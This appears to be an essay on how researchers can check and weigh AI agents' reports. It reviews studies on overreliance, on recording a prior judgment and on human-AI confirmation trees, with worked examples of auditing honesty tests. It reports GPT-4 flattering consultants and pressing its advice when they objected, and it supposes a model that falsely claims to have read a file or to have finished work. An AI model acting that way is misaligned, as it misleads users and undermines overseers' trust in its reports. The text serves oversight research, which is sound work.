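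Similarly, in the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, neither a warning before people wrote nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in their attitudes. But in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) conclude from three experiments that warnings did help.

Their participants pretended to be clinicians and classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased, according to whether dark or light cells were in the majority. An AI recommendation appeared above each of 60 images. It was right for 50 of them and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same 60/40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified 25 more images with the AI off. The table gives their error rates on the kind of image that the AI always got wrong. (For the second experiment, the figures are averages over two versions of the task.)

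| Experiment | What participants learned about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 adults) | Nothing about errors | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | It can be biased and make mistakes | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3 (243 adults) | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
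| 3 | It can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest a benefit, though in the first it was statistically significant only in the later half of the trials with the AI on. The third is much less encouraging. With the AI on, warned participants made almost as many errors as unwarned ones, and about eight times as many as people who had no AI. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people once the AI was off, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than the group without AI. But when they compared the warned and unwarned groups directly, the difference was not significant, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit but doesn't establish one.

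Participants in the first experiment who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and neither of the other groups guessed more accurately. Yet the participants who had read nothing copied the AI's mistakes more than the others did.

Vicente and Matute also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so there was no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had read the warning classified 59% of these images in the direction of the AI's earlier errors, while people who had not read it did so for 66%. Neither this difference nor the one in the first experiment was significant, so the warning had no detectable effect on the images that, in this study, come closest to a question on which competent experts may disagree.

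This may explain part of the conflict with the autocomplete experiments. Someone who classifies cells can respond to a warning by looking at the image again and seeing that the AI is wrong, but someone who writes about the death penalty has nothing comparable to check. She may agree with every sentence the assistant suggests, as the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed often did, and still end up with a one-sided essay. The warning's wording may also matter. According to Scientific American, it told the essay writers that they might be exposed to misinformation, and someone looking for false statements could easily miss a slanted selection of true ones.

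Warnings can sometimes protect opinions as well as facts. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a view that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data leaned towards sources favoured by their political opponents. This warning told participants the direction of the bias and linked it to the other side of politics. ChatGPT also argued openly in a conversation rather than finishing people's sentences, so participants knew which messages to distrust. These experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

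The warning in the ChatGPT experiment may also have done harm. The researchers had instructed the model to stay truthful and to argue for the consensus among economists. If that consensus is right, the warning made people less persuaded by good arguments. Vicente and Matute found no such harm. Their warned participants did just as well on images where the AI was correct, but they could check each answer by eye.

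An "AI can make mistakes" warning at the top of the report might prompt the researcher with the 40 tests to recheck whether the model passed test 17. It would give her little help in deciding how much 40 passes should raise her confidence. She could also overreact and discount a sound report because an AI wrote it.

### Careful checking

Many people barely check at all. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users in the logic-problem experiments rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. Shaw and Nave measured what happens when the AI's answer is wrong. Their three preregistered experiments used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.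 Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short, confident explanation. Using the assistant was optional, and participants consulted it on about half the puzzles.

In the first experiment, people without an assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. People with an assistant solved 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Having the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

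Shaw and Nave found that people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. This overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. More than half of the answers from people without an assistant were also wrong. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 31% is a better measure of the harm, since it compares randomly assigned groups. That drop is still large, given that using the assistant was optional.

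Payment and feedback help somewhat, but they don't fully protect people from an assistant's wrong answers. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who had neither payment nor feedback. But they solved only 45% of the puzzles when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64% when they had no assistant.

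In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the feedback may have mattered more than the payment. They always gave the two together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but two other teams found that payment did little. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and offered them a model that was usually wrong on such questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy fell from 27% to 9% with the model available, and that payment raised it only to 16%.

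If feedback is what helps, alignment researchers are in a poor position. A researcher can find out quickly whether a script runs, but she may wait months to learn whether a model that passed 40 honesty tests is honest in use, or she may never learn. Until then, the right answer will often be that she can't tell yet. In the film experiment, the share of people willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% when they had AI advice. The questions were trivial and the model was poorly suited to them, as the researchers intended. Still, a fluent report on 40 tests could plausibly make a researcher less willing to say she doesn't know when she ought to stay undecided.

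How much work it takes to disagree also affects how well people check. Participants in a study by Beck and colleagues were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. A review form that requires a written explanation only when the reviewer disagrees with the agent might therefore increase agreement, whatever the quality of the agent's work.

A more active way to check is to question the model. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and examined how GPT-4 responded when the consultants probed or disputed its advice. It first added statistics that supported its original recommendation. If a consultant persisted, its replies included apologies,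 flattery and promises of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. Under further pressure, its replies used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

This need not conflict with the evidence on sycophancy, because a model can agree with a person's objection and still keep its conclusion. GPT-4 told consultants "You are correct in your assessment" while continuing to argue for the brand it had picked. The study is mainly evidence about what the model wrote. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants gave in, and without a comparison group it would be hard to say how many would have chosen the same brand anyway.

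Questioning a model may tell a researcher little, because its reply may be nearly the same whether it is right or wrong. Suppose she doubts an agent's explanation of an odd transcript, thinks it 70% likely to be right, and asks the agent if it is sure. If the agent would stand by a right explanation 90% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time, its insistence should multiply her odds by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which raises her estimate from 70% to 72%. If she raises her estimate to 90% because the defence was long and detailed, though she could verify none of it, she would have been better off not asking. A model that backs down whenever someone objects is no more useful, because it does so whether it was right or wrong.

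GPT-4 dates from 2023, so how it responded when users disputed its answers is a poor guide to how a current model will respond. A current model might defend its answer for longer, give in sooner or admit the mistake. A researcher can measure this for the model she uses by taking transcripts she has already judged by hand and disputing the model's right and wrong readings in the same words. She can then count how often it keeps each kind of reading. If the two rates are close, she should give almost no weight to the fact that the model keeps its answer.

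The researcher can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat and having a second AI criticise the first one's output, though the second model may share the first one's mistakes. For the 40 tests, she could pick ten transcripts at random and grade them before looking at the agent's grades. If the agent mis-scored 12 of the 40, she has about a 98% chance of drawing at least one of those. She can't learn from this sample whether honesty on the tests predicts honesty in use, and she may still approach that question as the report framed it.

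## Does writing down a position before asking the model help?

Before she opens the agent's report on the 40 honesty tests, the researcher can write down what she thinks and how sure she is. When she is later 85% sure, she can compare that view with what she wrote instead of with her memory of what she thought before. Williams-Ceci and colleagues used the same method to detect an influence that most of their participants denied.

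A *recorded prior judgment* is a dated note of a person's conclusion, probability and reasons, written before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers who study advice use a formal version, the judge-advisor design. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, saw what one or more AIs predicted, and then predicted again. The difference between the two predictions shows how much they changed their prediction after the advice.

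### What goes in the note

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a note of this kind for accountants. Their software would hide the AI's panel until the accountant had recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it, and her confidence from 0 to 100. She would then read the AI's answer and write down where her reasoning differed. They haven't tested whether this improves anyone's judgment, but their list is a sensible starting point. An alignment researcher's note should contain:

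- The question, in words exact enough that she can't later swap it for an easier one. After a long report, "Will the model be honest in use?" can easily turn into "Did the model pass the tests?"
- Her conclusion and a probability.
- Her main reasons, including the best ones against her conclusion.
- What would change her mind, and by how much.

People will be tempted to skip the last item, but it is probably the most useful one later. If she writes beforehand that 40 passes should take her from 60% to about 75%, then a move to 85% needs an explanation. (Researchers who preregister a study make a similar commitment in public.)

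The reasons matter because they can change while the conclusion stays the same. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance on an AI when the person's first answer already matched the AI's. Someone who thought "probably honest" before and after reading an agent's report seems not to have been influenced, even if she has replaced all her own reasons with the agent's. A note listing her original reasons would reveal the change.

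A researcher should write down her position before she sees any AI's conclusion, including the one-line verdict in the message that announces the AI's report. She should also email the note to herself or commit it to version control, so that it has a date she can't quietly change. Otherwise she may revise the note after reading the report, sincerely believing she is only making it clearer.

She should also keep the note out of the prompt. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 US doctors work through diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the chat with the case. The model's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers had shaped its analysis anyway. A current model may follow such an instruction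 better, but it is safer not to depend on that. A model that has seen her view may also simply agree with it. If an agent can read her project folder, she should keep the note somewhere else. If she wants the model to compare the two views, she can show it the note after it has answered.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether making a judgment before seeing an AI's advice protects people from bad advice. The researchers asked 150 people from Spain to judge defendants in three criminal cases. In each case, all seven witness statements pointed to the same verdict. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

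Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. About half first saw the AI's rating and either confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgment with the rating off the screen. The others did these two steps in the opposite order.

| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgment, rating off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
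| AI wrong: answer with the AI's rating on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| AI right: own judgment, correct in both cases | 35.1% | 63.2% |

People who judged first were 66.2% accurate before they saw the AI's bad advice and 43.2% accurate afterward. The group that saw the advice before judging was 36.8% accurate, which was not significantly different from 43.2%. The gap between 66.2% and 36.8% therefore shows that the advice did harm, but not that judging first protects anyone from it.

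Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's rating and 32 were right afterwards. Only ten accepted the AI's wrong verdict, so the remaining 32 must have settled on "medium". They could truthfully have said that they had not followed the AI, yet its advice left the group with 17 fewer right answers. A researcher could shift in the same way from "this transcript looks like a lie" to "this transcript is ambiguous" and feel that she had resisted the agent's explanation, but the note she wrote beforehand would show the change.

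Where the AI was right, 35.1% of people who judged first were correct in both cases, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen the AI's advice. Because the first group had not seen the advice, the gap shows how much good advice can improve accuracy. A researcher loses that benefit if she treats her first answer as final.

A second, preregistered experiment with 260 people used nine cases, three of them with wrong advice, and a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average probability of guilt was 18 among people who judged first and 28 among people who had seen the AI's advice. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. But once the wrong advice was on the screen, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of those who started with the AI. On the cases where the AI was right, the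 apparent disadvantage of judging first disappeared.

In both experiments, recording a first judgment was much more useful for detecting a shift than for preventing one. The earlier answers let the researchers count how many people had abandoned a correct one. The participants were members of the public judging invented crimes, and nobody told them how often the AI erred, so the size of the drop may not carry over to alignment research. But the cases were easy, especially in the second experiment, and people still gave up answers that the evidence clearly supported. Agudo and colleagues conclude that people should judge first and use the AI for a second opinion, with a third party to settle any disagreement.

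Practice without the AI doesn't seem to protect people either. In the third experiment of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 99 people classified 40 cell images alone and then 40 more with an AI that was always wrong about one kind of image. Their error rate on that kind rose from 7% to 37% when the AI was added. Nearly everyone had shown that they could do the task alone, and about 81% of all the participants in the experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes. But practicing first is a weaker safeguard than recording a judgment each time, because people did not classify each of the later images themselves before seeing the AI's answer. The result suggests that a researcher who graded transcripts by hand last month still needs to write down her own reading of this month's before seeing the AI's.

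Another 98 people did the two halves in the opposite order. Their error rate on those images was 37% with the AI on and 33% after it was switched off, not a significant drop. So if a researcher has read the agent's reports for months, her "independent" note may already reflect some of its influence, and could reveal only what the latest report added.

### Evidence that answering first can protect people

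Other experiments are more encouraging. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. About 200 online workers took part, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with something similar. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who had decided before seeing it did better than people who saw it immediately, though they still followed some of the AI's errors.

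Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing also reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did. But they found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it, so a team may drop the practice even where it works. The benefits were largest for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so researchers may benefit more than most if they tend to enjoy it.

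The newest direct test, Yan's *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), used a task closer to research judgment. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose both a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence was a sign of low engagement. Seven experts set the right answers, which is probably the best standard available for questions of this kind.

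Half the advice was misleading. When it was, the trainees who had recorded their own choice first had 1.9 times the odds of ending with both the right plan and the right reason, compared with those who saw the advice first. Their odds of copying the misleading advice in full were 0.4 times as high. This comparison used final answers, given after everyone had seen the advice, so it shows a protective effect that Agudo and colleagues did not find.

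The results may differ partly because Yan's trainees had chosen a reason that they could compare with the AI's, while the mock jurors gave only a verdict. This is a guess, since neither experiment varied whether participants gave a reason, but it fits the advice to record reasons as well as a probability.

When the advice was good, the trainees who answered first had 0.82 times the odds of being right. The difference was not significant (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), so the true loss of accuracy could be zero or fairly large. Suppose that people who see the AI's advice first are right 40% of the time when it is bad and 75% of the time when it is good. Yan's odds ratios imply that people who answer first would be right about 56% and 71% of the time, a gain of 16 points on bad advice and a loss of 4 on good advice. Answering first would then improve overall accuracy only if more than about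 one piece of advice in five was bad. A strong model may well give bad advice less often than that on routine questions, but nobody knows its error rate on fuzzy ones, such as what 40 passes imply about a model in use.

Writing down an answer first did not improve doctors' scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, which is not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first did significantly better, by about nine points. The AI alone scored close to 90% and the doctors without it 75%, so they stood to gain more from its advice than they would lose from its errors. The doctors who answered first had also pasted their answers into the chat, which may have made the AI's advice to them worse. When a model is clearly better than the person at a question with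 a checkable answer, the main reason to write a note first is to keep a record.

### How much time it takes

Thinking before asking the model can backfire when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people played a city councillor responding to a company that had polluted the local water and was offering money in exchange for an end to lawsuits. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some of them biased or irrelevant, and write an essay defending a decision. A chatbot that could read the documents was available for the first third of that time, for the last third, throughout, or never. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how far to trust them, with deductions for errors.

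| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in the first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Chatbot throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Chatbot in the last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No chatbot | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had to start alone and got the chatbot at the end did worst. With 30 minutes, those who started alone did best. Zhi and colleagues found that this reversal was statistically significant, but the pairwise differences among the 30-minute groups were not. The evidence that waiting hurts under time pressure is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps when there is time.

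The logs suggest why starting with the chatbot might hold people back. Given 30 minutes instead of 10, people who began alone added about two more arguments that the chatbot had not supplied, while those who had the chatbot from the start added almost none. This second group also opened fewer documents while writing, although most had used the chatbot to summarise or clarify the material, not to ask for a decision.

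Writing down a position takes perhaps five minutes, but forming one worth recording can take much longer. A researcher who has an afternoon can think first. If her company needs an answer in ten minutes, she will probably do better to start with the agent's report and note that she had AI help from the beginning. Then her colleagues at least won't later count her opinion as independent.

### Reading the transcripts before the summary

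The agent's report contains both evidence and an interpretation of it, and the researcher can choose which to read first. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied reading order with Amazon products. In the preregistered experiment, 278 people rated each of four products three times: after reading a description, after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and after reading whichever they had not yet seen. Both the summaries and the reviews had positive and negative versions, so the two sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted.

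A summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its direction on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had roughly the same effect whether people read them before or after the summary.

People also misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, the summary influenced them more than the reviews did, but they ranked the reviews as more helpful. The opposite mistake occurred in about 5% of cases. Helpfulness and influence are slightly different, but the imbalance suggests that people underestimated how much the summaries influenced them.

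Shopping for a camera or a dog leash is very different from judging a model, and some of the summaries directly contradicted the reviews, which a competent agent's report would rarely do. People who read the summary first could still change their minds after reading the reviews, which is somewhat reassuring. So starting with the summary is most dangerous for a researcher who never reads the transcripts, or only skims them for confirmation. The finding that chatbot users opened fewer documents suggests that this is a realistic worry.

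The researcher would do better to read the transcripts before the agent's summary. She could read all of them if there are 40 tests, or a random sample if there are 4,000, and then write a second note before opening the summary. If she wrote 60% in her first note and 75% in her second, the transcripts account for the 15-point change. Any later change must come from the agent's commentary or from further thought.

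### Can the note itself become an anchor?

The main objection to the practice is that a written view can anchor someone as strongly as an AI's. Someone who has written "60%" may defend it because it is hers and reject good evidence as if it were undue influence. Huang and colleagues raise this problem about their own protocol, since an accountant's first estimate may be wrong. They also point out that moving towards sound advice is not harmful anchoring.

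Some evidence supports the objection. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people often discounted advice that was far from their first judgment, though clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who felt more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching, even after the analysis adjusted for who was right. This exploratory result came from only 27 participants, and because it concerns confidence, it doesn't show that writing an answer down makes anyone more stubborn.

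People who record a first answer still often move far from it. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and forecast again. Someone who starts at 60, hears 80 and ends at 70 has moved halfway, so the advice gets a weight of 0.5. Advice from a single source, whether an AI or a human expert, got weights of 0.55 to 0.65. Averaging the movement person by person gave lower figures: 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. When two AIs gave advice, people kept only about a third of the weight on their own first forecast. The doctors who answered before consulting the AI also often revised their answers. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

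In the essay experiment, thinking alone did seem to make people one-sided. People who had 30 minutes and no chatbot made an average of 4.4 more arguments for one side than for the other. Those who could use the chatbot for the last ten minutes made about as many arguments in total, but the gap was 3.4. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer before the chatbot became available, and then added about two arguments each for the offer that the chatbot had also given. So a first view can harden, but asking a model for the other side afterwards can partly undo that. What a researcher asks for matters, since nearly a third of the people with late access said they had used the chatbot mainly for reassurance.

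The evidence does not show that writing down a first view usually stops people from taking good advice, though Yan's results don't rule out a moderate harm. No experiment described here isolated the effect of the note by comparing people who wrote their view down with people who only formed one in their heads. Until one does, a few simple precautions seem worthwhile. The researcher can keep the note private, so that changing her mind doesn't embarrass her. She can call it a starting point and give a range as well as a single number. The line about what would change her mind also helps, because it lets her revise her view without feeling that she has given in.

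### When she has no view yet

Sometimes a researcher can't honestly put down a number. She may be new to honesty testing, or the agent may have used a method she has never seen. An invented figure would anchor her without giving her a useful baseline. She should instead record that she has no view, along with the widest range she finds plausible and the questions she would need to answer to narrow it. A note such as "Somewhere between 30% and 80%, and I don't know whether the model could tell it was being tested" is enough. It also leaves her free to answer "I don't know", which people in Capraro and colleagues' film experiment almost never did once they had AI advice.

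She can then use a model for orientation. Zhi and colleagues suggest that early help with an unfamiliar task should orient the person and leave the solution to them. She might ask what each kind of test requires the model to do, what a technical term means, or where the raw transcripts are. "What are the main findings?" may feel like an orienting question, but it asks for a conclusion. Even orienting questions carry some risk, since the early chatbot users in Zhi and colleagues' experiment had mostly asked for summaries and clarifications. She should therefore stop once she understands the material, read ten or so transcripts, and write a proper note before she asks for any interpretation.

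### Auditing the move from 60% to 85%

Suppose the researcher wrote this on Monday morning, before she opened the agent's report:

> I think there is a 60% chance that, in ordinary use, the model will avoid telling users things it has good reason to think are false. We saw little lying from the previous model, which supports this. But training rewards finished tasks, so the model may claim work it hasn't done, and it may recognise our tests. If it passes all 40 tests, I should raise my estimate to about 75%. If it makes even one false claim about its own work, with no innocent explanation, I should lower my estimate to 50% or less.

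By the afternoon she is at 85%. She had allowed for 75%, so she has ten points to explain. She lists everything that moved her and guesses how much each item multiplied her odds. Her odds rose by a factor of about 3.8, so her guesses have to multiply to that. She then checks each one against the transcripts and records.

| Reason for moving | Factor behind her 85% | What she finds when she checks | Factor she keeps |
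|---|---|---|---|
| The model passed all 40 tests | 2.0 | Her note anticipated this, and the transcripts support the grades, apart from one odd case | 2.0 |
| The report mentions a training fix for a known cause of lying | 1.2 | She hadn't known about it, and the training records confirm it | 1.2 |
| The report calls the one odd transcript a formatting slip | 1.3 | The model said it had read a file that it never opened, so a slip is possible but so is a lie | 0.8 |
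| No reason she can name | 1.2 | There is nothing to check | 1.0 |

The factors in the last column multiply to 1.92, which puts her odds at about 2.9 to 1 and her probability at 74%. That is close to the 75% she had planned for, but her reasons are different. The agent gave her a good reason, the training fix, which she would have discarded if she had followed a rule of returning to her original expectation.

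The odd transcript matters most. In her note, she had listed a false claim about the model's own work as a reason to become less confident. But after reading the agent's explanation, she counted the same transcript as mildly reassuring. Without the note, she might never have noticed the reversal, because the explanation was plausible and she didn't remember changing her mind.

The factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them makes sense only if the reasons are independent. If the training fix is part of why the model passed the tests, she has counted some of the evidence twice. She could also unintentionally adjust the numbers until she likes the answer. The table is useful mainly because each row gives her or a colleague something to check. The exception is the row with no reason she can name, which she drops for now. An experienced researcher's hunch is sometimes right, so she can add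 the row back if she later works out what the hunch was based on.

She has also read the agent's explanation of the odd transcript. She may still be giving it too much credit, or too little now that she suspects it swayed her. Before she settles on 0.8, she could give the transcript to a colleague who hasn't seen the report and ask what the model was doing.

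## How should independent human and AI judgments be combined?

In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. For example, when a researcher and an AI disagree about a transcript, a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's report can read the transcript and decide between them.

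Usually, the AI advises and one person makes the final decision. This works better if the person records her own view before seeing the AI's, but she must still decide whether to trust the AI over herself, which the tree makes unnecessary.

### The tree against the adviser

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the two arrangements on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. In these datasets, for example, dermatologists had diagnosed skin cancer, and members of the public had tried to spot deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. The team paired people who had judged the same case without AI, treated one as the first judge and the other as a possible tiebreaker, and calculated how often the tree would have been right. They compared this with how often people were right after seeing the AI's advice.

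The tree did better than the adviser arrangement in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. This was true even in the five studies where the same people had judged the cases alone before they got advice.

It lost mainly because people stuck to their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. Tiebreakers, who didn't know what the AI had said, reached the same right answer 71% of the time. In these datasets, an AI that disagreed with a person was right more often than it was wrong, so keeping one's own answer was usually wrong, even though it may feel like good epistemic hygiene.

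The comparison somewhat favours the tree, because the tree uses more labour. It needed a tiebreaker for 22% of the book reviews and 49% of the hotel reviews, and most of the other datasets fell in between. Nobody tested an adviser arrangement that also had a second person to consult. The tiebreaking judgments were simulated from old answers, so the people who gave them didn't know they were settling a dispute.

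### A worked example

Let *p* be the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right. Assume that everyone's errors are independent. The tree's accuracy is then

p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with her. In the third, only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it.

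For the adviser arrangement, let *h* be the share of right contrary advice that people accept and *f* the share of wrong contrary advice that they accept. Its accuracy is

p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × a × h.

Suppose that people are right 70% of the time and the AI 77%, which was its average across the ten datasets. Berger and colleagues found that people accepted 34% of right contrary advice and 20% of wrong contrary advice. In 10,000 cases, this gives:

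| First person | AI | Cases | Right with the tree | Right with the AI as adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5,390 | 5,390 | 5,390 |
| Right | Wrong | 1,610 | 1,127 | 1,288 |
| Wrong | Right | 2,310 | 1,617 | 785 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 690 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 8,134 | 7,463 |

The tree is right about 81% of the time and the adviser arrangement about 75%. The AI alone would score 77%, so a person who takes its advice in this way makes the result slightly worse. The tree does better only in the third row, where only the AI is right, and it does worse in the second row, where only the person is right.

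### When the AI is wrong

For safety work, the second row matters more. In the real data, when the AI was wrong, the tree's accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than that of people with AI advice, and about 17 points lower than that of people without AI. When the AI was right, the tree's accuracy was about 10 points higher than that of people with advice. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right about three-quarters of the time.

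People's reluctance to change their answers hurts them when the AI is right, but it helps when the AI is wrong. People who had the right answer kept it 80% of the time when the AI contradicted them. In the tree, the first person can't stick to her answer, because the decision passes to a tiebreaker. The tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, well below the 70% that the worked example assumes. This is probably because blurry images and very convincing fakes tend to mislead both people and AIs.

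So the tree prevents the AI from influencing anyone's judgment, but the AI's errors can still affect the result. The AI has a vote, and if the tiebreaker independently makes the same mistake, the wrong answer gets a majority.

The last row of the table is a problem for both arrangements. The first person and the AI agree in 6,080 cases, and in 690 of these (about 11%) both are wrong. Nobody looks at those cases again. These shared mistakes occur even though the example assumes independent errors. The averages in the real data imply a figure of roughly 15%.

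*Correlated errors*, meaning mistakes that several judges share, make this worse. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by largely the same team, gives formulas for the case where one judge sometimes copies another. Suppose the first person's answers are moderately correlated with both the AI's and the tiebreaker's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.3, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With the same accuracies as before, the first person and the AI agree in 73% of cases instead of 61%, but 18% of their agreements are wrong instead of 11%. A team that saw agreement rise might think its process was improving when it was getting worse.

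The tree's overall accuracy falls to 76%, just below the AI's 77%. That fits the earlier paper's results on six datasets. In all six, the tree was less accurate than the AI alone, but it beat a majority vote of three people by 2 to 10 points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. A team that uses the tree because it can't trust an AI alone may therefore lose some accuracy on ordinary cases.

### Spot checks of agreements

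Medical statisticians faced the same problem when comparing a new diagnostic test with an imperfect old one. Some investigators ran a third test only where the first two disagreed and assumed that the results were correct where they agreed. The US FDA warns against this in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* because it knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the disagreements. Investigators must also check at least a subset of the agreements against a reference standard, the best available method for establishing the truth.

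For the researcher with the 40 honesty tests, this means taking a random sample of the transcripts that she and the AI both marked "honest" and examining them more thoroughly, since a third quick reading might repeat the same mistake. If the model said it had read a file, she can check the system's records to see whether it opened the file.

A modest sample can rule out a high error rate but not a low one. If a researcher checks 30 transcripts from a large set on which the human and AI judgments agreed, and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the set are wrong. To lower that limit to 1%, she would have to check about 300, also without finding a mistake. With only 40 tests, she might as well check them all.

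If she can't check everything, she should check extra cases where a mistake would matter most, in addition to a random sample. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) compares rules for choosing which parts of an AI's assessment people should review. Rules that considered whether a part helped to predict the outcome did consistently better than one that only chose the parts on which people would probably disagree with the AI most. For example, a false claim about finished work probably reveals more about a model's honesty than a possibly misleading rounded number, even if people argue more about the rounding. She should keep the random sample separate, since only that sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate.

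Spot checks can also help keep the tiebreaker independent. A tiebreaker who receives only disputed transcripts knows that each one is disputed, and may guess which side the AI took. If the researcher mixes in some agreed transcripts without labelling them, the tiebreaker can't infer that a transcript is disputed from being asked to read it. The agreed transcripts also get a second human reading, though they may still need the more thorough check.

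### When a false "safe" is the worse mistake

The tree treats both kinds of error alike, but a lie that everyone misses may help an unsafe model reach the public, while a false alarm may waste an afternoon. One remedy is to count a transcript as honest only if the person and the AI both clear it, and to investigate it if either flags it.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain a lie, and the person and the AI have the same accuracies as before on honest and dishonest transcripts. If their errors are independent, the tree misses about 19 lies and wrongly flags 168 honest transcripts, while the veto misses 7 lies and wrongly flags 415. The veto catches about 12 more lies but raises 247 more false alarms, so it is worth using if missing a lie is more than about 21 times as bad as raising a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet when a false alarm means only a second look, but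 it may not be met when a false alarm delays a release.

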